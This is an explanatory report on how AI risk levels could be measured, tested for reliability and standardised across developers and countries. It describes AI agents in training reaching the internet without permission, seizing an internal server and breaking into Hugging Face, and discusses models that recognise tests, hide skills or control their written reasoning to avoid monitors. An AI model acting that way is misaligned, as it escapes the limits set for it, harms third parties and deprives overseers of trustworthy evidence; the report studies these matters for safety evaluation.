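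Capability gain is harder to measure because the assessor has to know what attackers already have. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model flood a website with traffic until it goes down. Criminals can buy this service on the black market, so the gain is zero unless the model does it better. But two assessors may know of different services, or disagree about how much better the model must be to count as a gain. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in June 2025 that how to set a baseline for models "remains an open question", yet assessors using its jailbreak scale now need a baseline for every report. Even with CVSS, which has no such baseline, separate raters often give the same flaw different scores.

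A level also needs an agreed response. Other organisations have attached consequences to CVSS scores. Under the payment card industry's rules, for example, a business generally fails a security scan if it has a flaw rated 4.0 or higher. Anthropic promised a shared playbook for jailbreaks, but version 1.0 only covers how to score them. A government and a developer could agree that a jailbreak was "High" and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model, block more requests or monitor for misuse while engineers fix the flaw.

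### A level that falls as tools spread

Anthropic illustrates its moving baseline with the Log4Shell flaw. If someone had used a jailbreak in December 2021 to make a model find the flaw, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the level high. If someone did the same today, the level would be CJS-0, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it.

Log4Shell is now at opposite ends of the two scales, with a rating of 10.0 under CVSS and zero under CJS. Both ratings are useful, because the owner of an old, unpatched server needs to know that an attacker could take it over, and an AI developer needs to know that stopping its model from finding Log4Shell would protect almost nobody.

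With Log4Shell, the danger fell along with the rating because software makers issued repairs and scanners began to detect the flaw. But a rating can also fall while the danger grows. Suppose only one model can find unknown flaws in hospital software, and someone jailbreaks it. Assessors would rate the jailbreak very highly. A year later, anyone can download three models with the same ability, but hospitals have hardly improved their defences. The jailbreak now adds nothing to what attackers already have, so its level is zero, even though patients are in more danger than before.

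The level can therefore fall because either defenders or attackers have caught up. The Forum warns that a level of zero does not mean harmless, but a customer or minister who sees only the level may well think it does. A second rating against a fixed baseline would show them that the jailbroken model can do as much as before. If the second rating stays high while the first falls, one developer can no longer remove the remaining danger by repairing its safeguards, and the warning needs to reach the hospitals.

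## How could the reliability of a level be tested?

A warning level can fail in four ways. An assessor who grades the same model twice may choose two different levels. Two assessors may disagree. All the assessors may agree on a level that has little to do with how dangerous the model is. Or they may reach the right level only after the harm has happened.

No published studies seem to have measured how consistently people assign levels to AI models. The best evidence comes from studies of people who grade software flaws, and a trial for AI could use similar statistics.

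### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, each grade the same 50 models as "High" or "below High".

| | B: High | B: below | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: High** | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| **A: below** | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| **Total** | 15 | 35 | 50 |

The laboratories agree on 40 of the 50 models, or 80 per cent, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each laboratory labels 70 per cent of the models "below" and 30 per cent "High". If they assigned those labels at random, both would choose "below" for 49 per cent of the models (0.7 × 0.7) and "High" for 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58 per cent.

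Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of rater agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The kappa for these laboratories is about halfway between the two. Customers may find it more useful to know that B disagrees with A's rating for five of the 15 models that A calls "High".

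Kappa also depends on the mix of models. Suppose the two laboratories agree that 44 models are "below" and two are "High", and disagree on four others, with each laboratory calling two of them "High". They agree on 92 per cent of the models, but kappa falls to 0.46 because two laboratories that call nearly everything "below" would agree most of the time by chance. If both called every model "High", the formula would give zero divided by zero. The organiser of a trial should therefore include many models near the threshold and publish the whole table along with kappa.

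Fifty models is also a small sample. A kappa of 0.52 from 50 models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.79. A trial would probably have to include old models to reach even 50.

On a scale with more than two levels, ordinary kappa counts a disagreement between "High" and "Critical" the same as one between "Low" and "Critical". Weighted kappa counts disagreements between nearby levels as partial agreement. The organiser should fix the weights before the trial, since they can change the result a great deal.

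### How consistently people grade software flaws

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who had used the software vulnerability score CVSS for an average of six and a half years. They randomly divided the participants into two groups and asked each person to score four flaws from short written descriptions. After first asking experienced users which parts of the score cause arguments, they concentrated on three: where the attacker has to be, whether the victim has to do something, and whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable software.

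They measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answers would have. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when the answers agree no more than random ones would.

| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the damage spread? | Five different flaws | No (about 60%) | 0.04 to 0.08 |
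| Must the victim act? | Malicious code stored on a web page | Yes (58%) | 0.02 |
| Must the victim act? | Malicious code in a link | Yes (76%) | 0.25 |
| Where must the attacker be? | Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | On the victim's computer (about 60%) | 0.21 |
| Where must the attacker be? | Flaw in Google Chrome | Anywhere on the network (about 70%) | 0.33 |
| Where must the attacker be? | Interception of traffic | Anywhere on the network (about 60%) | 0.75 |

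The figure in the last row is high partly because Finn's coefficient counts a neighbouring answer as partial agreement. Participants were about as divided on this flaw as on the others, but most of the minority chose the neighbouring answer (a nearby network).

On whether damage can spread, one participant wrote: "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

Disputes like these can change a flaw's level. One example is malicious code stored on a web page, where the attacker needs no account and can read and alter a little data. An assessor who thinks that the victim must act and that the damage cannot spread scores it 5.4, which is "Medium". One who disagrees on both points scores it 7.2, which is "High".

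Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again, mixed with two that were new to them. Of these participants, 68 per cent gave at least one of the repeated flaws a different severity level. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43 per cent) differed from the original level.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement in everyday work. Wunder and colleagues deliberately picked contentious questions, and their participants worked alone, whereas about ten people usually take part in a real assessment. But disagreement also arises in ordinary cases. In an earlier survey that Wunder and colleagues cite, Holm and Afridi chose most of the flaws at random, and 38 per cent of the severity ratings still differed from those in the official US database.

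Wunder and colleagues found that participants who had used CVSS for longer scored no more accurately, while those who consulted the official documents during their work did better. About 30 per cent of participants had never read these documents. When asked what one part of the score covers, 57 per cent gave the same wrong answer. The guidance was spread over three documents. The designer of an AI scale could put worked examples in the form that assessors fill in, and test whether assessors understand the terms before they grade anything.

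Some participants worked backwards from the answer they wanted. One deliberately entered the wrong position for the attacker to get a low score, because the score from the correct position seemed too high. That participant had nothing to gain from the result, but a developer's own assessor might, which is a reason to publish the component scores as well as the level.

### Rules that do not settle the answer

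Unlike CVSS users, who have a formula, AI assessors often have to interpret a paragraph, and they cannot agree reliably if it allows several answers.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (SaferAI, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The table shows the median for each group of criteria, and what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

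| Group of criteria | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Analysing and evaluating risks, which includes setting thresholds, has the lowest combined score. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Many also did not commit to a particular response to a risk, using phrases such as "may consider" even for decisions as large as pausing development.

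The SaferAI researchers conclude that vague commitments make a company's decisions hard to predict. To test this, someone could give ten outsiders a framework and the test results from a past release, hide the company's decision, and ask them to name the level and predict the company's response. If the outsiders all gave different answers, the framework would be too vague to support a comparable level, however honest the company was. If they all agreed but the company had done something else, the problem would lie with the company's judgement or with evidence it had not published.

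The scores reflect what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and several companies have since revised their policies. The criteria also come from a risk management framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped carry out the assessment, so a low score partly means that a company has not adopted the approach SaferAI prefers. But the researchers published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. A second team could score the same documents independently and calculate how well the two teams agreed.

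### Blind trials and outside replication

Laboratories that test water, blood or food check their work through proficiency trials. An organiser sends each laboratory a portion of the same sample without revealing the right answer, and afterwards calculates a score for each:

z = (reported result − accepted value) / expected spread

Suppose the sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and competent laboratories normally differ by about 1. A laboratory that reports 11 has a z-score of 1, and one that reports 13.5 has a z-score of 3.5. By convention, a score within 2 of zero is acceptable and a score of 3 or more in either direction calls for action, so the second laboratory must find out what went wrong.

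An organiser could run a trial like this for AI in two rounds. In the first, all the assessors would assign a level from the same file of test results, so any disagreement would come from their judgement. In the second, they would get a fixed budget to run their own tests on an unnamed model. If they agreed on the file but not on the model, the organiser would know to standardise the testing before rewriting the definitions. The organiser could also repeat a few files months later, under new names, to check whether each assessor assigned the same level again. The design would be much the same whoever appoints and pays the assessors.

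Hiding a model's identity would be difficult, since a developer's staff might recognise the model's style and a model's output often reveals who made it. The organiser could make guessing harder by including older models and altered copies. Including some models with a known answer, like the lead sample, would also help. For instance, the organiser could train a model to show a harmless skill only if the user gives a password, and see which laboratories find the skill.

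An unusually high result would have to be treated differently in an AI trial than in a chemistry trial. A laboratory that reports far more lead than the others has probably made a mistake, but one that gets much better performance from a model than the others may be the only one that tested it properly. An organiser who relied on z-scores alone could fail the best laboratory in the trial, so somebody would have to read the records of its successful runs before failing it.

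Outside replication takes less work, because one organisation only has to repeat another's test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains a partial example. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and reported a score of 55.5 per cent. SecureBio ran its own virology test on the model with OpenAI's content filters switched off, and the model's best score was 53.5 per cent. The two sets of questions may not be identical, but the results are close, and both are far above the 31 per cent that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold.

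Outsiders cannot replicate a test when its material is private. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, notes this problem with OpenAI's perplexity scores, which come from the company's own code.

Anyone repeating a test also needs its scoring rules. On OpenAI's test of tacit laboratory knowledge (what people usually learn by doing), the threshold is 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 65 per cent if refusals counted as failures and 83.8 per cent if they counted as successes. Two teams that agreed on every answer could therefore put the model on opposite sides of the threshold because they scored refusals differently.

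### False alarms and misses

Assessors who always agree still need to know how often their alarms are right. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous enough to be rated "High", and that a test is correct 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the model is that dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 4.5 | 9.5 | 14 |
| **No alarm** | 0.5 | 85.5 | 86 |
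| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

On average, the test raises 14 alarms, of which 4.5, or about a third, are true. Most are false because harmless models greatly outnumber dangerous ones. If half of the 100 models were dangerous, 90 per cent of the alarms from the same test would be true. To judge an alarm, a developer therefore has to consider both the test's accuracy and how common dangerous models are among those it tests.

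A second test of the 14 models, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave about five alarms, four of them true. However, the two tests together would miss nearly one in five dangerous models, compared with one in ten with the first test alone.

The right balance between false alarms and misses depends on how much harm each does. A false alarm can delay a useful model and keep defenders from using it, while a miss can let criminals have a dangerous one. A more cautious test might catch 99 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly flag 20 per cent of the others. It would raise 19 false alarms instead of 9.5 and reduce the misses from 0.5 to 0.05, so it would be the better choice if a miss did more than about 21 times as much harm as a false alarm. This reasoning supports OpenAI's practice of acting when it "cannot rule out" a level, as long as readers know that many such alarms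 will turn out to be false.

A second test helps most when its errors have different causes from those of the first. For example, a model that behaves differently whenever it recognises a test could pass both tests.

### Models that recognise a test

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. It warns that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

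OpenAI checks for what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, rewarded or monitored and not only about the task. A second model reads the reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol writes before it acts and flags any metagaming. Sol did this somewhat more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, particularly in impossible coding tasks. OpenAI suggests treating such results like those from a test whose questions were in the training data.

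A model that recognises a test can appear safer or more dangerous than it is. It might behave well because it expects to be checked, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. It might also behave recklessly because it mistakes a realistic setting for a toy one.

The monitor can catch metagaming only if the model writes it down. In some tests the rate of detected metagaming fell during training, which could mean that Sol had stopped thinking about the grader or had only stopped writing about it. OpenAI therefore also measures how well a model can control its written reasoning when a user tells it to, for example by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 0.4 per cent. These rates are low enough that the reasoning is still useful evidence, but Sol's higher score suggests it may become less reliable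 in later models.

Another approach is to make tests look like ordinary use. OpenAI takes past conversations with GPT-5.5 and has a new model write the last reply. OpenAI found almost no metagaming in these replies. When it tried the method on GPT-5.5 itself and checked the results against real figures, its estimates of how often the model produced prohibited content were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The method is good for measuring common misbehaviour but much less useful for setting a "High" or "Critical" level, because ordinary users rarely ask for a complete cyberattack.

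To find skills that a model is hiding, testers can train it briefly on a few correct answers. If its score jumps, it probably had the skill already, since a few examples are seldom enough to teach a difficult one. The method is not conclusive, because a model may learn quickly or go on hiding the skill. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI advised developers to track whether their models recognise tests and to set thresholds for blocking models that do so too often. For a common scale, assessors could publish how often a model recognises tests beside its level, so that readers would know how far to trust a low one.

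### Tests that have become too easy

A model can also reach the top of a test's useful range. OpenAI used four tests to decide whether the GPT-5.6 models were "High" for biological and chemical risk. It set three of the thresholds near the 80th percentile of expert scores and based the fourth on the answers most experts gave.

| Test | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.5% |
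| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 84.1% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.0% |

The models passed three of the four tests. But GPT-5.5 had scored higher on two of those three, and OpenAI thinks these two tests may be saturated, meaning that further differences in score are mostly noise. Only the virology result is above its threshold and free of that doubt. OpenAI describes the "High" rating as precautionary and accepts that trials with people in real laboratories might change it.

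Saturation can make a level look more reliable than it is. If every new model passes the test, all the laboratories will agree on "High" and nobody will notice that the test no longer separates a slightly dangerous model from a very dangerous one. OpenAI gave the same two "High" ratings to all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the smallest, although it says their abilities differ. For "Critical", it used three harder tests of biological design, and none of the models passed any of them. Harder tests make the differences between models visible again, but the results can't be compared with those of older models unless somebody runs the new tests on the old models too.

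### Did a level warn of the Hugging Face break-in?

Assessors can also compare the level a model was given with what the model later did. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case so far, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training have reached the internet without permission; around this time an internal team notices some of it |
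| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server, and shuts it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 9 July | OpenAI publishes its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, rating it "High" in cybersecurity |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

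The incident involved two models, one of which was GPT-5.6 Sol, rated "High". The other, an internal research model about as large as Sol, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and does not appear to have published a level for it. In its first statement, OpenAI called this model "even more capable" than Sol and promised to review the incident under its Preparedness Framework. The agents were taking a test meant to measure the research model's cyber abilities, so the danger arose while OpenAI was still gathering the evidence for a level.

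Sol's level, "High", described roughly the right kind of danger, since it means that a model can automate attacks. Sol also played a smaller part in the break-in, mostly repeating attacks with methods and login details that other agents had found. OpenAI had kept Sol below "Critical" because, although it could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI cautioned at the time that such thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used or combined with other tools". In July, agents shared notes, login details and working methods, which a test of one agent at a time would not have measured.

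The level still gave no useful warning of where the harm would occur. Most of the duties OpenAI attaches to "High" apply to release, and this was an internal test. OpenAI ran the tests without the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Even if assessors had rated the research model "High" in June, the rating alone would not have required OpenAI to stop. OpenAI first warned that a model might be "Critical" more than three weeks after the break-in, and that model, Astra, had not taken part.

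The break-in did not change Sol's level either. OpenAI again rated the updated version it released in August "High". This is consistent, since the scale grades ability, which the incident had not changed, but someone who followed only the level would not have known about the break-in.

The better warnings came from the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert two weeks before the break-in began, and the company concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that on 19 July a third model, from the same family as Astra, used material that earlier agents had left behind to create a new administrator login. A common scale could require developers to regrade immediately after events like these instead of waiting for the next release.

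Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later tested its new monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the break-in. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the recording.

That is a sensible test of whether a warning arrives in time, but an easy one, because the engineers already knew what the incident looked like. A fairer replay would use incidents they had not seen, mixed with thousands of uneventful runs to count the false alarms. A real incident in September provides some of this evidence: when a model in training reached the internet by a different route, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In June, however,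 staff had investigated an alert and still advised that the test need not stop, so a test of timeliness has to cover staff decisions as well as software speed.

To check levels properly, assessors would need data on many incidents. For each one, developers could record the model's level at the time, the safeguards in use, the number of agents involved, and when they first used the model internally. Researchers could then test whether "High" models cause more incidents than others for the same amount of use. They would have to compare models with similar safeguards, because a well-guarded "High" model may cause fewer incidents than a weaker model that nobody monitors.

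### What nobody can calibrate yet

People can check a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains on days given a 70 per cent chance of rain, but they cannot check a probability of catastrophe this way. If 20 "Critical" models were each used for a year without causing a catastrophe, the true chance for each model could still be as high as 14 per cent a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show that it was below 1 in 1,000, assessors would need about 3,000 such years of use without a catastrophe, and by then the models and defences would have changed many times.

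Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma. AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that waits for conclusive data may therefore act too late, but one that acts early may entrench measures that don't work.

Assessors can produce some evidence without waiting for accidents. OpenAI, for example, now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its test systems. Such exercises show whether a model can get past a particular barrier, but not how often criminals will attempt an attack or how much damage a successful one would do.

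Smaller harms are common enough to count, but they are an unreliable guide to large ones. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks a year that cost $1 million each, and that attacks become ten times rarer each time the cost rises tenfold. An attack costing $1 billion would then happen about once in ten years. If attacks became only five times rarer at each step, it would happen almost every year, and if they became 20 times rarer, about once in 80 years. An assessor with ten years of perfect records on the million-dollar attacks would still not know which of these figures to use.

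## Who would set common levels, and could countries agree on them?

Several laws now require the largest developers to document their thresholds, but each developer still decides where to set them. Proposals made in 2026 would give that decision to a body funded by the developers or to the US government. None of these proposals would automatically apply to developers in China.

### What the present rules standardise

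The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual measure of training compute. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools", but the Act doesn't name them. For now, the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, supplies a procedure. Each signatory defines its own tiers for each risk, mostly by capability, and justifies accepting the risk its model poses, so two signatories can both comply with tiers that don't match.

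Signatories send their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Officials there can compare the companies' reasoning. The public gets summaries at most, and only where publishing them would help assess or reduce a risk.

The Code allows one kind of comparison between models. A company may skip some steps, such as outside evaluation, if its new model is at least as safe as a reference model that has already been through the process. But the company must know a good deal about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and it will rarely know this about a rival's closed model.

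California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year have the fullest duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million if they break it. The law defines catastrophic risk but lets each company set its own thresholds, so a developer can be fined for breaching a strict threshold while a competitor that keeps to a lax one complies.

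Some companies have written separate documents to comply with the law. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, much as OpenAI added a second scale. Outsiders then have to work out which document governs the company's decisions. SB 53 leaves room for a common scale, because a framework must explain how the developer uses national and international standards. If a common scale existed, a company that ignored it would have to explain why.

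New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, so it too relies on each developer's own framework. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days in most cases. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will publish yearly reports, which it could use to compare the frameworks it receives.

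The fourth set of rules is federal and mostly secret. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials use classified benchmarks to decide which models to review. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the administration finished its testing framework by early August but had not published it as of September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or disclose that a review took place.

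| Rule | Who sets the thresholds | Are two developers' levels comparable? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Each developer | No, though officials can compare the reasoning | Summaries, where useful |
| SB 53 | Each developer | No, but the definition of catastrophe is common | Frameworks and summaries of risk assessments, with redactions |
| RAISE Act | Each developer | No | Frameworks, and yearly reports by the state |
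| Executive Order 14409 | Federal officials | Possibly, but only to officials | Nothing, unless a company or the government volunteers it |

The federal review is the best placed of the four to produce comparable levels, because the same officials can run the same tests on every company's models. However, outsiders learn less from it than from the other three.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the practical use of the review is to let the government learn early what new models can do, including in offensive hacking, knowledge it would want to keep private anyway. Developers also can't train their models on a secret test.

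De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that the government can publish a threshold while keeping the test secret. For decades, export-control rules have stated the encryption key length or processor performance at which a licence is needed, while officials have kept their own assessments classified. Similarly, the government could announce that it reviews any AI model able to take over a simulated company network without help, but keep the simulated networks secret.

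De Mooy's argument is stronger, since Semafor's case doesn't require the threshold itself to be secret. But a developer has to measure a model's hacking ability and can't simply read it off like the length of an encryption key. A developer whose model was close to the published threshold still couldn't be sure how it would do on the secret test.

### A standards body that developers pay for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by developers and overseen by the US government. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. TechCentral reports that independent technical experts would make up most of the new body's board, and that it would test models for cyber, biological and "deception" risks. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up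 to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them to enter the US market.

One body would test every company's models with the same tools and scoring rules, which would make levels easier to compare. It could also pay industry salaries and revise a test faster than a government department can usually revise a rule. Developers would know the tests in advance, which Anthropic did not in June, when an export-control order took Fable 5 offline. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI backed the plan within a day. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is not a member of the Frontier Model Forum, called it a good starting point.

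Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that a voluntary body would achieve much. He notes that the Basel committee on banking and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, succeeded because ignoring them carried real penalties. FINRA has the same advantage because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. A developer that disliked its grade from a voluntary body could leave.

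David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, objects that the body would be too strong. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He thinks the term "self-regulating" disguises an agency that would approve models before release, and he expects the wait for approval to help China win.

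Wheeler's objection applies to the voluntary stage of the plan and Sacks's to the compulsory one. Whether queues form would depend mostly on staffing. Suppose ten developers each submit four models a year and a review takes 30 days. The body would need to run 40 × 30 / 365, or about 3.3, reviews at once on average. It could keep up if it had enough testers for four at once, though models that arrived together might still wait. If it had enough for only three, its backlog would grow by three or four models a year.

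News reports describe a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would be hard to keep the authority independent because the developers it grades would pay for it. An independent majority on the board would help, but the companies could still threaten to cut the budget if the law didn't fix their contributions. An agreement among the three would cover the scales that outsiders most often try to compare, but it wouldn't settle whether xAI, Meta or a Chinese developer had to accept the results.

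### An agency that can block a model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have the final say. In June he compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass inspection by the Federal Aviation Administration. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

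Under the same plan, outside experts would examine each model and the company's own safety assessment, and could say publicly whether they agreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Public disagreement would be useful even without the fines, because customers would hear about it if OpenAI called a model "High" and the outside experts thought it was "Critical".

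Amodei went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development but argues that developers must slow down enough to proceed safely. He sets out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises:

- Developers would assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
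- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test and audit models, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the access of an employee.
- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- The government could stop the training or deployment of a model that had reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

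The last principle amounts to an enforceable common scale. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, Amodei suggests that an agency such as CAISI, the AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), should set both the capability thresholds and the matching safeguards. Under this proposal, the agency could block a model that lacked the safeguards even if the model posed no imminent danger.

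The waiting period also needs a common measure, because somebody has to decide which models are "much more capable" than the last. OpenAI's perplexity thresholds, proposed the same day, would be one way to decide this. Anthropic is trying out its own waiting period of only 14 days.

The best argument for an agency is that voluntary promises protect the public only while every company keeps them. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's view that one company backing out is enough to put people at risk. In February his own company, Anthropic, dropped its pledge to pause development, which shows how easily such promises lapse.

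The main objection is that a government could misuse the power to block. After the Fable 5 shutdown, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that officials could now use export controls against any AI company they found inconvenient. Amodei's agency would have to follow a defined procedure, so it would have less freedom than officials had in June. But a president could still bypass that procedure by using export controls, unless Congress restricted those as well.

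A Hot Air article suggests that Anthropic is writing rules that suit itself, and argues that the likely evaluators have close ties to the company. Much of the article is gossip, but few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of those who can have worked for or with a developer. A law could limit conflicts of interest by barring evaluators from holding shares in the companies they assess or taking money from them. The article also quotes a critic who says that today's frontier models take about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, a hundred times the limit in sample legislation that Anthropic has circulated. If that legislation keeps June's revenue and spending tests, though, most small developers would still be exempt.

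Other critics find the plan too weak. thezvi supports the idea of risk reports but can't see how to specify one that a determined company couldn't game. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar would outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". Enforcing such a ban would still require a threshold and a way to test which models had crossed it.

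Congress may soon be more receptive to AI regulation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, although Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, published a plan in October for NIST to write risk-based standards and for auditors to check that developers meet them before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* notes that she could return as the committee's chair.

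A federal law need not replace state laws. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting the federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling". States could then require safeguards at a lower level of capability than it does. Levels would stay comparable as long as states used the federal tests, but if each state wrote its own, a developer might have a different level in each state.

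### Federal hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, which circulated in mid-November 2026, proposes federal AI hazard levels modelled on nuclear and biosafety categories. In those fields, people know what a category requires before work starts. A similar AI scale could therefore set precautions for training and internal tests, where the Hugging Face break-in began. If it followed the nuclear rules closely, a developer also couldn't justify a lower level by citing a filter that might fail.

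The difficulty is measuring AI risk, which can't be weighed like a stock of plutonium. Government thresholds can also be slow to change. The plutonium threshold lasted almost 20 years, while OpenAI's models went from "High" to "Critical" in seven months. Congress would do better to set the levels and duties in law and let an agency update the tests.

Much of this could be combined with the other proposals. An industry-funded laboratory could run the tests, a federal agency could decide which results put a model at each hazard level, and the law could say what must happen next. Developers would then supply money and expertise without choosing their own thresholds. This would take more coordination than using a single agency, but no one organisation would have to be quick, expert and independent of the companies at once.

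### How China's scales compare

China sets numerical pass marks that apply to every developer. Its basic safety requirements for public generative AI services require each company to test its model on a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. Neither the EU nor the US has anything as uniform. But the Chinese requirements mostly concern what a model says, including whether it respects "core socialist values", rather than whether it can break into a network. Each company also assembles its own bank of questions, so the results aren't fully comparable.

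China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework shares Western concerns about misuse and loss of control. It suggests grading risk by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. The European Code and the American companies put much more weight on capability. A powerful model that only a few researchers could use might therefore get a lower grade under China's framework than under the American companies' policies.

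The closest Chinese counterpart to the American companies' scales is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It has "yellow lines", which are early warnings like Google's alert thresholds, and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory and its partners applied it to Chinese and American models and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one. Those models are now well out of date, but the exercise shows that testers in one country can grade both countries' models on one scale without waiting for a treaty.

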